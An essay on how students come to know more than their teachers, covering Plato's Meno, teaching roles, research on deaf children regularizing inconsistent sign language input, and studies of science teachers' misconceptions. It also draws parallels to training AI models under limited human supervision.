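# How students come to know more than their teachers, and what this suggests for training AI under limited human supervision

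## What it means to surpass a teacher

A student surpasses a teacher by doing better on the same task, by the same measure. This is common. Pupils correct their schoolteachers, doctoral students outdo their supervisors, and many champions could beat the coaches who trained them. But students also often fail to surpass their teachers, and copy their mistakes and repeat them for years. Philosophers, psychologists and economists have each studied parts of the subject. AI researchers took it up more recently, because people now train AI systems whose work they cannot fully check.

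If knowledge comes from teachers, it is puzzling that a student can end up knowing more than they do. A version of this puzzle appears in Plato's *Meno*, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato* dates to about 385 BCE. As Beale (2019) explains in *Can you teach what you don't know?*, Plato held that we cannot teach virtue because we do not know what it is, which assumes that people can teach only what they know. *Image and Original in Plato's Meno* traces the resulting regress, in which an educator's knowledge rests on an earlier education, which rests on an earlier educator. If each educator passes on at most what he knows, the stock of knowledge can never grow from one generation to the next, yet it plainly has grown.

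School reformers make a similar claim. McKinsey's *How the world's best performing school systems come out on top* (2007) states in the title of its first chapter that the quality of an education system "cannot exceed the quality of its teachers". This is false if it means that individual pupils cannot surpass their teachers. As a claim about whole systems, it compares results with teachers' quality, which are different things, and it is hard to see what test could refute it.

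Plato's answer was that learners already have the knowledge. In the passage reprinted in EdTech Books' *Can We Learn?*, Socrates tells Meno that all enquiry and all learning is "but recollection". Few people today would accept that as an account of how anyone learns chemistry, though part of it is reasonable, since a learner may arrive with an ability that the teacher only has to draw out. The philosopher Catherine Elgin gives a more usable answer in *Education and the Advancement of Understanding* (1999). She holds that understanding grows by "bootstrapping", in which people start with what they think they know and build from there, and that methods and standards matter as much as facts. A method can produce answers that the person who taught it never had. For example, a child who has learned long multiplication can multiply numbers that her teacher has never multiplied. Teachers can even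 pass on something useful along with a false theory. Astronomers once taught that the Sun goes round the Earth, and the observations and geometry they taught with it helped later astronomers to reject the theory.

### One question, a whole skill, or everyone alive

A student can surpass a teacher in small ways or large ones. The smallest is to get one question right that the teacher gets wrong. If a teacher can answer 90 of 100 questions and a student 60, and their mistakes are unrelated, the student will be right on about six of the ten questions the teacher misses, despite knowing far less overall. Most stories about a pupil who corrected a professor are of this kind, and they are weak evidence that the pupil surpassed the professor in any larger way.

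A student surpasses a teacher at a whole skill by scoring higher on a fair sample of tasks. Showing this requires giving both of them the same test, and schools rarely test their teachers. The student need not be exceptional. Someone other than the two of them wrote the answer key, and the student may still know less than the textbook contains.

Surpassing everyone alive differs from surpassing a teacher, because no teacher, colleague or book could have supplied the whole answer, and nobody already has it to check against. Elgin's account also covers this case. Beale reports her observation that academics "lead" graduate seminars but "teach" classes, and that two people who are roughly on a par are engaged in "collaborative investigation". Elgin regards this as a difference of degree, but it is large enough that pupils often beating their teachers at single questions gives little reason to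 expect that they will discover things no one knows.

### What a teacher does

*The cultural evolution of teaching* (Brandl, Mace and Heyes, 2023) uses a definition common among evolutionary biologists, in which a knowledgeable individual teaches by changing its behaviour in a way that helps a naive one to learn. Of the several types of teaching it lists, three matter most here. In "direct active teaching", the teacher explains or demonstrates. In "evaluative feedback", the teacher responds well to good performance and badly to mistakes. In "opportunity provisioning", the teacher alters an activity so that the learner can take part without too much difficulty or danger.

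The same person can be strong at one of these and weak at another. People who are good at something cannot always teach it. In Plato's *Meno* (in the 1924 translation), Socrates gives the example of Aristeides, an Athenian whom everyone admired. He gave his son the best training that masters could provide, but the son turned out no better than other men. Judging work can also be easier than doing it. A diner who cannot cook can tell that the soup has too much salt, and checking a completed sudoku takes a minute, while solving it may take an hour. But judging whether a long contract protects a client takes nearly as much skill as drafting it.

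Each role limits the student differently. A student who learns only by imitating demonstrations has little beyond the teacher's own performance to learn from. A student who learns from the teacher's verdicts can go further, up to the best work that the teacher can still tell apart from slightly worse work. Past that point the verdicts are no longer informative, and the student may learn to produce whatever the teacher mistakes for quality. The teacher limits the student least when choosing tasks, since he can assign problems he couldn't solve himself, but the student then needs feedback on the attempt from another source.

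### Where the rest of the skill can come from

Most students have more to draw on than one teacher. They have their own aptitude, including the patience to practise. They can learn from other people, who may be better than the teacher at some part of the skill, and from books by people they will never meet. They can also learn from the task itself. A badly built arch can fall down even if the master approved of it, and a chess player who loses knows that something went wrong even if the coach praised every move. This kind of information, which comes from the task rather than from anyone's opinion, is called outcome feedback.

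A student can surpass a teacher by learning from other people and books, but only up to the best that anyone has written down or can demonstrate. To go further, the student has to combine ideas that nobody has combined before, or reason and experiment. With all these ways to learn, it is hard to tell how much of a student's success is due to the teacher. If a girl beats her teacher at algebra after working through a better textbook at home, the teacher may have contributed very little to her advantage, so her success is poor evidence of what weak teaching can achieve.

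### Surpassing that needs no explanation

Some students will surpass their teacher in aptitude simply because each teacher has many students. A teacher at the 80th percentile of aptitude for a subject has more of it than 80% of people. In a class of 30 unselected pupils, six on average will have more aptitude than that teacher, and the chance that none will is 0.8³⁰, or about one in 800. Even a teacher at the 99th percentile, who will usually be the ablest person in the room, will teach about nine abler pupils among 900 over a career.

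The typical real teacher ranks below the 80th percentile, at least on general skills. Hanushek, Piopiunik and Wiederhold (2014), in *The Value of Smarter Teachers*, used an international survey that gave teachers and other adults in 31 countries the same numeracy and literacy tests. The median teacher ranked at the 68th percentile of all adults in numeracy and the 71st in literacy, and country medians ranged from the 53rd to the 81st. If today's pupils grow up to resemble today's adults, about nine students in a typical unselected class of 30 will become better at these skills than the median teacher, without any special method.

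Aptitude predicts achievement but doesn't guarantee it. An able ten-year-old does not yet outscore her teacher, and she may never do so if nobody teaches her the subject or she loses interest. But when a few talented students surpass their teacher, talent is the first explanation to consider. We need another explanation when most of a class surpasses the teacher, or when a learner does so with hardly any other source to draw on.

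### Selection effects and effect sizes

Talent also distorts comparisons between teachers. Suppose two piano teachers each raise every pupil's score by 10 points. One holds auditions and accepts pupils who already score 60. The other accepts everyone, and those pupils start at 40 on average. The two groups finish at 70 and 50, and parents conclude that the first teacher is much better, although the whole 20-point gap was there at the start. The first teacher's apparent advantage is a selection effect, meaning that it arises because better students went to that teacher.

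Hanushek and colleagues asked whether more skilled teachers produce more skilled pupils. Comparing classrooms would exaggerate the teachers' contribution if strong students tend to end up with highly skilled teachers. The researchers therefore compared countries, using the median skill of each country's teachers, which does not depend on which pupil sits in whose class. But a country that prizes education may have both skilled teachers and parents who help with homework, so they also compared each pupil's mathematics with the same pupil's reading. Pupils did relatively better in the subject where their country's teachers were relatively stronger. Parental help that benefits both subjects equally cannot explain this result, but a national tradition of mathematics that lifts teachers and pupils alike still could.

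Researchers measure the size of such differences with effect sizes. *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions* (Kraft, 2020) gives the usual formula, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. In the international survey, the average teacher scored 292 in numeracy and the average adult 259, with a standard deviation of 55. The effect size is (292 − 259) / 55, or 0.6.

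Whether an effect size like this is large depends on the field. As a rule of thumb, the psychologist Jacob Cohen suggested treating 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. These thresholds are far too high for education. The Center for Global Development reports that Kraft found a median effect of 0.10 in randomized trials of education programmes in high-income countries, and that he proposed calling anything above 0.20 large. An effect of 0.10 would move a pupil from the middle of the distribution to about the 54th percentile. Kraft (2023), in *The Effect-Size Benchmark That Matters Most*, found that 36% of effects were below 0.05.

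Effect sizes from different tests are hard to compare. *Illusion of comparability among standardised effect sizes* covers 197 studies of early reading programmes in poorer countries, and on tests the researchers had designed themselves, one more correct answer could be worth anything from 0.08 to 0.80 standard deviations. The size of a standard deviation also depends on the group being measured. Hanushek and colleagues found that pupils scored 0.10 to 0.15 standard deviations higher for each standard deviation of teacher skill, where the teacher figure measures the spread between countries' median teachers. That spread is narrow, since the full range from the lowest country to the highest is only about as wide as one standard deviation among individual adults. A modest improvement in teachers therefore went with a modest improvement in pupils, and skilled teachers are clearly worth having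 even though their skill does not limit how skilled their pupils can become.

### AI models as students

A language model such as the one behind ChatGPT also learns in part from people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages of its training. In pretraining, developers train the model to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text, which takes weeks or months and gives it broad information about the world. Developers then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples, which often pair a question with a label, meaning an answer that somebody has supplied or marked as correct. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, each attempt receives a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. The reward can come from people's preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs.

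These stages are fairly similar to the teaching that human students receive. Labelled answers show the model how to do a task, rewards provide feedback on its attempts, and developers choose the tasks. Pretraining is more like reading a library written by a vast number of authors. The person who writes labels or gives ratings is therefore never the model's only teacher, and may contribute only a small part of what it can do.

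In distillation, developers train a student model on the outputs of a more powerful teacher model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that this cannot directly advance the state of the art, because a better model must already exist. When the teachers are people, however, the student increasingly performs better. According to the same report, by early 2026 leading systems performed at or above the level of human experts on standardised tests in a growing range of subjects.

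Human supervision of AI training is limited when people can judge only some of a model's work, or judge it with errors. One cause is that the work is too hard for them. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) called humans "weak supervisors" of future models that might write millions of lines of code too hard for experts to understand. The other cause is that there is too much work for even competent reviewers to check. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points to the code and experiments that AI systems produce when they do AI research, and reports no known literature on extending human oversight to output on that scale. Researchers call attempts to supervise well under these conditions scalable oversight. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes the central difficulty as getting a reliable reward when human supervision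 is scarce or less capable than the system. Having another AI model do the judging does not solve this problem, because models' judgements can be brittle and exploitable.

A supervisor who knows less than the model he supervises may still be able to help it improve. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) notes that his labels can be noisy, incomplete or systematically wrong, and proposes asking him for a critique instead. In its experiments, comments from a weaker model improved a stronger one, though the weaker model did not have to solve the task or grade the whole answer. This suggests that the role of judge, already distinguished from a teacher's other roles, can be divided further into grading an answer and commenting on it.

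OpenAI had small models train larger ones to test two opposite expectations about what happens when a weak supervisor trains a strong model. The strong model might learn to imitate the supervisor's errors. Or it might already have the ability from pretraining, so that a flawed signal is enough to draw it out, which is similar to Socrates's claim to Meno that learning is recollection. Human students have done both. Explaining what separates the two outcomes requires knowing what the teacher supplied, where the rest of the student's skill came from, and when the teacher's mistakes were passed on. It also requires knowing which of those answers still hold when the student is an AI system and the teacher is a person who cannot fully check its work.

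## A deaf child who signed better than his parents

A deaf boy whom researchers call Simon learned American Sign Language (ASL) only from his parents, yet became better at it than both of them. His parents are also deaf, but they learned ASL only after the age of 15, and people who start a language that late usually keep making grammatical errors however long they use it. *Statistical language learning* (Newport, 2016) cites an estimate that only 5 to 10% of deaf signers are native users. Many deaf children therefore learn from parents who sign imperfectly, and they meet no fluent signers outside the home.

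Singleton and Newport (2004), in *When learners surpass their models*, tested Simon at age 7 on ASL verbs of motion. Each verb combines several meaningful parts, called morphemes. The hand's movement shows how something moves, and its shape shows what kind of thing it is. The other hand can stand for a second object, such as one that the first passes. The researchers compared Simon with his parents and with eight children whose parents were native signers.

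According to Newport's later summary, Simon's parents produced the morphemes correctly about 70 to 75% of the time, and Simon almost 90%. Other summaries put the parents' average at 65%. On most morphemes, Simon did as well as the eight children whose parents signed fluently.

Simon's parents used the correct forms, mixed with errors. For most morphemes, they used the correct form more often than any other, and Simon used it nearly all the time. Linguists call it regularization when a learner uses the teacher's most common form more often than the teacher does. In frequency matching, the learner instead reproduces the teacher's proportions, errors included. If Simon had done this, he would have signed about as well as his parents.

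### Scattered errors and consistent errors

Simon did not improve on all of his parents' signing. The handshape they used most often for vehicles was wrong, and he used it more often than they did, 73% of the time compared with 67% for his father and 47% for his mother. Hudson Kam and Newport (2009), in *Getting it right by getting it wrong*, regard this as the best evidence that Simon had no other source of good ASL, since a fluent signer would have shown him a different handshape.

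Simon did better than his parents even on some handshapes that they got wrong more than half the time. For the handshapes that stand for secondary objects, his parents were right 43% and 37% of the time, and Simon was right 59% of the time. For airplanes, they were right 44% and 11% of the time, and he was right 67% of the time. Mandelshtam and Komarova (2014), in *When Learners Surpass Their Models*, point out that this is possible if the parents used several different wrong forms, each rarer than the correct one.

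Suppose a teacher signs a word correctly 40 times in 100 and divides the other 60 equally among three wrong signs. Each wrong sign appears 20 times, so the correct one is still the most common, and a pupil who always uses the most common sign will be right every time. If a second teacher signs the word correctly 43 times in 100 but uses a single wrong sign the other 57 times, that pupil will be wrong every time, even though this teacher is slightly more accurate. For a learner who regularizes, whether the teacher's errors are scattered or consistent can matter more than how often the teacher is right. For the same reason, shared misconceptions in school science and recurring mistakes in the labels used to train AI are more worrying than an equal number of random errors.

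A girl called Sarah had a much worse teacher than Simon did. *Learning a Language from Inconsistent Input* (Austin, Schuler and colleagues, 2022) describes her case, which comes from a doctoral dissertation by Ross. Sarah learned ASL from her hearing mother, who produced the required motion morphemes only about 15% of the time and otherwise varied a great deal. At age 10, Sarah produced them 76% of the time. If the figures are right, a learner can extract a rule from a teacher who rarely follows it, provided nothing else in the teacher's signing is as regular.

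### Invented languages

Nobody recorded everything Simon saw his parents sign. To control what learners are exposed to, researchers invent small languages and teach them in the laboratory. One part of the language varies, usually a short meaningless word that follows the noun and works a little like "the".

Hudson Kam and Newport (2005), in *Regularizing Unpredictable Variation*, taught such a language to children aged 5 to 7 and to adults. In one version, the little word followed 60% of the nouns in sentences, at random. Of the seven children who learned this version, five became consistent, one by always using the word and four by dropping it altogether. Leaving it out may well have been the most common pattern the children heard, because the nouns appeared alone in vocabulary drills. With those drills included, the word followed only about 35% of nouns. The groups were very small, and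 two of the four adults in the same condition also dropped the word.

Austin and colleagues got clearer results with an easier language. Over five sessions, children and adults watched films of puppets and heard sentences describing them. Every noun came with either "ka" or "po", one of them 67% of the time and the other 33%, in no predictable pattern. The participants then described new scenes. Adults used the more common word 67% of the time, almost exactly as often as they had heard it. Children aged 5 and 6 used it 86% of the time, and by the last day 11 of the 15 used it in all or all but one of their answers.

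Two further experiments varied the proportions and added children aged 7 and 8. In the last one, the most common word appeared only 40% of the time, another appeared 20% of the time, and ten more appeared 4% of the time each.

| Share of the commonest word in what learners heard | Ages 5–6 | Ages 7–8 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67%, one rival | 86% | not tested | 67% |
| 60%, one rival | 73% | 60% | 63% |
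| 40%, eleven rivals | 81% | 49% | 45% |

Whether the youngest children regularized a word depended on whether it was more common than its competitors. They regularized a word they heard 40% of the time about as strongly as one they heard 67% of the time, but they mostly avoided a 40% word when they heard its only alternative 60% of the time. This matches the pattern in Simon's secondary objects, now under controlled conditions, although the last experiment included only 11 young children.

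The young children regularized only when the variation had no pattern to learn. In another version of the 67/33 language, four of the six nouns always took one word and the remaining two always took a second, rarer word. The children learned both words, and by the final day they used the rarer one correctly 81% of the time, so they were not simply ignoring rare words.

The tendency fades early. Seven- and eight-year-olds behaved much more like adults than like children two years younger. Adults can still regularize, but the teacher's usage has to be more varied. Hudson Kam and Newport kept the main word at 60% and split the rest among 2, 4, 8 or 16 alternatives. The more alternatives there were, the more adults favoured the main word, and with 16 they used it almost 90% of the time.

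Matching is a poor strategy for guessing correctly. In a classic experiment, people guess which of two lights will flash next, when one flashes at random 70% of the time. Most adults guess that light on about 70% of trials, which makes them right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Always guessing it would make them right 70% of the time, and young children are more likely to come close to doing this. The task doesn't involve language, so children's advantage on problems like Simon's probably isn't specific to language.

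It is not clear why young children do this. They may remember the most common form better than the others, or they may find it harder than adults do to hold back the first form that comes to mind. Researchers have tried to make adults behave like children by overloading their memory, with mixed results. In the 60/40 experiment, young children rated sentences with the rarer word almost as highly as sentences with the more common one. They had evidently learned the rarer word even though they seldom used it, which fits the second explanation better. But children find rating tasks difficult, and in the experiment with twelve words they rated the second most common word much lower than the most common one.

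### Warning learners about the teacher

Adults might also match a teacher's variation because they assume it means something. Perfors (2016), in *Adult regularization of inconsistent input depends on pragmatic factors*, proposed that adults expect the variation to be predictable and think their task is to reproduce it. When these assumptions weaken, adults regularize more. In one experiment, adults learned object names whose endings varied. Those told that their examples came from an earlier participant who might have made mistakes were more likely to settle on one ending.

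A warning of this kind does not always work. In *Adults regularize variation when linguistic cues suggest low input reliability*, Chen and Schuler (2022) taught 134 adults a written language with five plural endings, one used 60% of the time and the others 10% each. Adults regularized more only if they were warned about mistakes and the rare endings also looked like typing errors, such as "kka" for "ka". In a spoken version with 79 other adults, half were told that the speaker had started learning the language a month before and made a lot of mistakes. They believed this and rated her proficiency far lower than the other half did, but they copied her variation just as faithfully. Adults in the spoken version regularized more when the rare endings sounded like mispronunciations of the common one.

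So seeing errors that looked like errors helped learners more than knowing that the teacher was unreliable. The result is somewhat ambiguous, because people may have misheard "ga" as "ka" and never noticed the variation. It also doesn't address the worst case, in which the teacher makes the same error consistently. Such an error looks like the rule, and even a learner who knows that the teacher makes mistakes can't identify it from the teacher's usage alone.

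### When regularizing loses something

Variation that looks random to a learner may mark a real distinction. In *When regularization gets it wrong*, Schwab, Lew-Williams and Goldberg (2018) taught 20 adults and 20 six-year-olds a language in which one little word went with female puppets and another with male ones. A book and a ball each took one of the words arbitrarily. The learners heard one word twice as often as the other.

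Adults chose the right word for 99% of the familiar puppets, and for 90% of new puppets whose word depended on their sex. Children scored 59% and 50%, where guessing would give 50%. Seventeen of the 20 children relied heavily on one word, and six of these chose the less common one. A separate group of children the same age labelled every puppet's sex correctly, so the children could tell male from female but did not use this difference to choose the word. On average they used the more common word 63% of the time, close to the 67% they had heard, so anyone looking only at the average would have thought they were matching frequencies.

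When the researchers let another 20 children choose between the two words, none strongly preferred either, and they were right about familiar puppets 67% of the time. Children over-simplified only when they had to produce the word themselves. Schwab and colleagues think children fall back on the easiest word to retrieve while they are still learning a complicated system. This would explain why the children in the easier experiment with "ka" and "po", who had five sessions instead of one, learned which nouns took which word.

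Children who say "goed" for "went" are at a similar stage, and they grow out of it because the adults around them say "went" every time. Simon's parents could not correct him about vehicles in this way, because their own usage favoured the error.

### A learner that takes small steps

Mandelshtam and Komarova asked whether a child needs inborn knowledge of grammar to improve on an inconsistent teacher. They built a mathematical model of a learner who has none.

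In the simplest case, a rule has a correct form and a wrong form, and the teacher uses the correct one with frequency v. The learner also has a frequency, its current chance of using the correct form. This can be 0, 1/L, 2/L and so on up to 1, where L is the number of steps between never and always. The learner's frequency goes up one step each time the teacher uses the correct form, unless it is already at 1, and down one step each time the teacher uses the wrong form, unless it is already at 0. With L = 10, a learner at 0.6 moves to 0.7 after a correct example and to 0.5 after a wrong one.

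The learner never stops moving, but after many examples it spends a stable share of its time at each level. For the shares to be stable, it must move up from each level as often as it moves back down from the level above. Upward moves have probability v and downward moves 1 − v. The learner must therefore spend r = v/(1 − v) times as long at each level as at the level below. If the teacher is right 70% of the time, r is 2.33, and because this factor applies again at every step, the learner spends most of its time near the top. Averaging over all the levels gives the learner's long-run frequency of correct use:

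P = 1 + (1/L) × [(L + 1)/(r^(L+1) − 1) − 1/(r − 1)]

For L = 10 and v = 0.70, r^11 is about 11,160, so the first term in the brackets is about 0.001. The second term is 0.75. P is therefore 1 + 0.1 × (0.001 − 0.75), or about 0.93. A teacher who is right 70% of the time produces a learner who is right about 93% of the time, without outside help.

For v = 0.43, r is about 0.75 and the same formula gives about 0.26, so the learner is now worse than the teacher. This is roughly the case of the vehicle sign, where the wrong handshape made up 57% of what Simon saw if he watched both parents equally. The model predicts that he would use the wrong handshape about 74% of the time, and he used it 73%. The agreement is partly luck, since L need not be 10. With L = 5 the prediction would be 66%, and with L = 20 it would be 85%.

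The number of steps, L, determines how strongly the learner regularizes. If L = 1, the learner repeats whichever form it met last, and P equals v, which is exact frequency matching. As L grows, each example changes the learner less, and P approaches 1 for any teacher who is right more than half the time. But a learner who takes smaller steps needs more examples to settle, and more still when the teacher is less consistent. Singleton and Newport had suggested that Simon at 7 might have reached only the stage of a much younger native signer on handshapes, and Mandelshtam and Komarova show that their model would produce such a delay.

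With only two forms, the model cannot explain the secondary objects. Simon's parents were right 40% of the time on average, and for L = 10 the formula predicts that he would fall to 19%, but he rose to 59%. The general version allows more forms. Each time the teacher uses one, that form gains a full step and the others share the loss equally. Suppose the correct form appears 40% of the time and two wrong forms 30% each. The correct form gains one step in 40% of examples and loses half a step in the other 60%, so it gains an average of 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 of a step per example, even though the teacher is usually wrong. Mandelshtam and Komarova proved the effect for two forms and demonstrated it with simulations for more.

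The model shows that a very simple learner could do what Simon did, but not that Simon learned this way. It also doesn't explain why adults should take larger steps than children. The model fit his overall scores only approximately, partly because the published scores average over several morphemes.

Children do seem to bring some preferences of their own to language. In most of the world's languages, adjectives and numerals go on the same side of the noun. Newport reports an experiment, then still in progress, in which learners were taught a language that always put one before the noun and the other after it. Adults learned this order, but among children aged 4 and 5, 94% preferred to put both on the same side. A preference like this can override even a perfectly consistent teacher. It improves the learner's performance only if it fits the language being learned, which it did not here.

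### Words he never saw

Simon is only one child, and researchers studied him closely because his circumstances were unusual. Ross followed three other deaf children who learned ASL from late-learning hearing parents, and found a similar improvement. In a larger example, deaf children in several Nicaraguan schools developed a new sign language in the 1970s and 1980s. Younger children made fuller use of grammatical devices that older signers used inconsistently. But nobody has detailed records of what each child saw, so it is harder to separate what the children learned from what they added.

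All this evidence concerns grammar, where the same choice comes up again and again. Learners have much less to work with in vocabulary. In a comparison of families using British Sign Language, hearing parents used fewer different signs and handshapes than deaf parents did when playing with their deaf children, who were aged two to five. The hearing parents' children also more often gave no answer when asked to name a picture. Their parents' limited signing is a plausible cause, though these children may also have started seeing sign language later. A child who has seen three versions of the sign for "airplane" can work out which is the usual one, but if her parents don't know the sign for "harbour", she will have to learn it from somebody else.

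## School teachers tested on the questions they teach

Summer is warmer than winter because the Earth's axis is tilted, which gives longer days and a higher Sun. Most people instead answer that the Earth is closer to the Sun in summer, though it is closest in early January. According to Harvard Gazette's *Understanding student weaknesses*, studies have found this belief in as many as 95% of people, including most college graduates. Researchers call a wrong belief a misconception when many people share it and it makes sense to them. In a classroom, learners meet the wrong answer most often, as Simon did with the vehicle handshape at home.

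Teachers can hold misconceptions too. Philip Sadler, who directs the science education department at the Harvard-Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics, studied how much a teacher's own knowledge of a question affects what pupils learn about it. In the study, which he and his colleagues published in 2013, teachers and pupils took the same test. *Understanding Misconceptions* (Sadler and Sonnert, 2016) describes the study in full.

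### Twenty questions for teachers and pupils

The 181 teachers taught basic physics and chemistry in American middle schools, mostly to pupils aged 13 or 14. They had taught for an average of 15.6 years, though only 17% had a degree in a physical science. Their 9,556 pupils answered 20 multiple-choice questions at the start, middle and end of the school year. The teachers answered the same questions, and for each one they also picked the wrong answer they thought pupils would choose most often.

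The researchers keep the 20 questions private because teacher training programmes still use them, but they have published two similar ones. One asks what happened to the wax of a candle that has burned away completely. Only 17% of pupils chose the right answer, that it had turned into invisible gases, while 59% thought that all of it had melted and dripped to the bottom of the holder. Those 59% made up 71% of the pupils who got the question wrong. The other question asks what happens to mercury when it is heated until it becomes a gas. On that one, 38% of pupils knew that it is still mercury, and only 42% of those who got it wrong chose the most popular wrong answer.

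Sadler and Sonnert say that a question has a strong misconception if at least half of the pupils who get it wrong choose the same wrong answer. Twelve of the 20 questions in the test meet this definition, including the candle question but not the mercury question.

The teachers answered 82.5% of the misconception questions correctly and 84.5% of the others. They were much worse at predicting their pupils' mistakes, and on average identified the most common wrong answer for only five of the 12 misconceptions. The table gives the pupils' gains over the year, in standard deviations of their starting scores.

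| What the teacher knew about the question | 8 questions without a strong misconception | 12 questions with one |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher was wrong | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Teacher was right but didn't know the pupils' usual mistake | 0.77 (all teachers who were right) | 0.40 |
| Teacher was right and knew the pupils' usual mistake | | 0.56 |

These gains cover a whole school year, so they are not comparable to the 0.10 typical of education programmes, which is a difference between two groups. The differences between rows are more informative. On questions without a strong misconception, pupils whose teacher knew the answer gained 0.46 more than pupils whose teacher did not. On misconception questions, they gained only 0.03 more, unless the teacher also knew what pupils usually got wrong.

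Knowledge of the particular question was what mattered. A teacher who understood electrical circuits and what pupils get wrong about them had no noticeable advantage in teaching chemical reactions.

### Why the right answer was not enough

Pupils who have no opinion about heated mercury can accept the right explanation when they hear it. But pupils who think that candle wax drips away already have an explanation, and they have seen wax drip. If the teacher tells them that burning produces gases, they may agree but still assume that the gases come from the wick.

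Sadler also told the Harvard Gazette that many pupils believe squeezing a lamp's power cord will dim the light, because they think of electricity as water in a garden hose. They still believe this after stepping on cords and seeing nothing happen. A correct account of electric current probably won't change their minds either, unless the teacher connects it to the cord.

A teacher who knows about the hose idea can address it. Sadler suggests choosing a demonstration that bears on the mistake and asking pupils to predict the result first. With the candle, the teacher could collect the drips, weigh them and ask why they weigh so much less than the candle did. A teacher who doesn't know about the misconception has no reason to do this and may think the lesson went well.

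Spotting pupils' mistakes is therefore a separate skill from knowing the subject, and many teachers lack it. *Evolution* (2022) describes a survey in which Tim Hartelt showed 182 practising and trainee biology teachers pupils' statements about evolution. The teachers had to say whether they agreed with each statement and, if not, which wrong idea lay behind it and how they would respond. How well they did this varied widely, and experience helped.

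The benefit of knowing pupils' mistakes could be larger than the 0.16 measured in Sadler's study (0.56 − 0.40). Each question had four wrong answers, so a teacher who guessed would pick the most common one a quarter of the time. Some of the teachers who appeared to know their pupils' mistakes had probably guessed correctly, which would have lowered that group's average gain.

It could also be smaller, because nobody assigned pupils to teachers at random. Teachers who can predict mistakes may be the ones who listen to their pupils, and they may be better at other parts of the job too. Years of experience could not explain the results, but the researchers had no measure of general teaching ability. The teachers were also volunteers, and only 181 of the 620 who signed up supplied usable data.

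The same research group later repeated the study in high-school biology, with 29 questions, nearly 80 teachers and 2,749 pupils, and found much the same pattern. Where the misconception was weak, pupils gained about twice as much if the teacher knew the right answer, whether or not the teacher also knew the usual mistake. Where it was strong, pupils gained about twice as much if the teacher knew both, and knowing only the right answer was no better than being wrong. A more detailed analysis, question by question, did find a benefit from knowing only the right answer. For the strongest misconceptions, pupils of these teachers were about 10 percentage points more likely to be right at the end of the year than pupils whose teacher was wrong. Pupils whose teacher also knew the mistake were a further 10 points ahead. Knowing only the right answer therefore probably helps, though less than most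 people would expect.

### Whether teachers pass on their own misconceptions

When the middle-school teachers got a misconception question wrong, most of them chose the same wrong answer as their pupils. A teacher who believes that the wax dripped away will not list that answer as an error, which helps explain why teachers got a question wrong but still named the pupils' usual mistake in only 2% of cases.

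Those classes gained 0.37 standard deviations on the questions that their teachers got wrong, so some pupils surpassed their teacher there. If pupils simply copied their teachers, the classes should have got worse or stayed where they were. Pupils did not come close to surpassing their teachers in the subject as a whole. The average pupil got 37.7% of the questions right at the start of the year and 42.9% at the end, about one more question out of 20.

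Pupils who were good at reading and mathematics accounted for most of this. The later tests included two reading and two mathematics questions, and 73% of pupils got at least two of the four right. This group made moderate gains in science even where the teacher was wrong. Sadler and Sonnert suggest these pupils may have learned from textbooks, homework or other pupils. The remaining 27% made no significant gain on misconception questions, whether or not their teacher knew the answer. On the other questions, they gained only if the teacher knew the answer. Some of them may not have been trying, since nothing depended on the test.

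Students can give more right answers and still pick up their teacher's mistakes. Suppose that at the start of the year 17% of a class have the right answer about the candle, 59% believe that the wax dripped and 24% believe something else. If 25% are right a year later and 70% believe in dripping, the class has improved but has also moved towards its teacher's misconception. There is some evidence of something like this in the biology study. Among pupils who answered a question correctly at the start of the year, about 20% got it wrong at the end if their teacher was right, and about 30% if their teacher was wrong. Many of these pupils must have guessed the first time, but that should be equally true of both groups. The extra 10% may have learned the wrong answer from their teacher, or may only have lacked a teacher who could confirm the right one.

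To trace misconceptions from teacher to pupil, Yates and Marek (2014), in *Teachers teaching misconceptions*, asked 35 biology teachers in Oklahoma and 536 of their pupils whether they agreed with 23 statements about evolution. The average pupil held 8.98 misconceptions before the lessons and 9.46 afterwards, partly because pupils who had been undecided often settled on a wrong answer. The average increase was 0.20 for pupils of the better-informed half of the teachers and 0.82 for pupils of the other half.

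That is what we would expect if teachers pass on their misconceptions, but the results for individual statements are mixed. For 22 of the statements, Yates and Marek could compare teachers who held the misconception with teachers who did not. When the teacher held the misconception, the change in pupils' beliefs was worse for ten of these statements, better for another ten, and no different for two.

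Only two of the differences were statistically significant, and they were in opposite directions. About a third of the teachers denied that there is a large amount of evidence for evolution. The share of pupils who denied it rose by 22 percentage points in these teachers' classes and fell by one point in classes whose teachers accepted the evidence. The other significant difference was on the misconception that a scientific theory is a "best guess" or "hunch". The share of pupils who believed this fell by 19 points if their teacher believed it too, but by only one point if their teacher did not.

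With 22 comparisons, about one should be significant by chance, and the odd result about theories, which rests on only five teachers who held the misconception, may well be that one. The result about the evidence for evolution is much stronger (p = 0.0001), but the calculation treats pupils in the same class as independent, which makes any result look more certain than it is. Parents may also have contributed, since a town whose biology teacher doubts evolution may have many parents who doubt it too.

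Yates and Marek conclude that there is little doubt that teachers may be sources of misconceptions, or at least spread existing ones. That seems fair for one of the 22 beliefs, but overall, the number of misconceptions a teacher held accounted for only 2.9% of the variation in pupils' final scores.

A study of beliefs about climate change also had mixed results. Stevenson, Peterson and Bradshaw (2016), in *How Climate Change Beliefs among U.S. Teachers Do and Do Not Translate*, surveyed 24 science teachers and 369 pupils in coastal North Carolina. Pupils were more likely to believe that the world is warming if their teacher believed it, but their views on whether humans were the main cause had no detectable relation to their teacher's. Only 12% of pupils had a teacher who held the scientific view that humans cause most of the warming, while 30% of pupils held it themselves. Pupils who knew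 more facts about the climate were more likely to hold this view.

A fair number of pupils were right about the cause when their teacher was wrong. It was a mild test, though, because the teachers who were wrong all thought that human and natural causes were both at work. The survey therefore can't show how pupils would have responded to a teacher who blamed nature alone. It was also done only once, so it can't separate what pupils learned in class from what they already believed.

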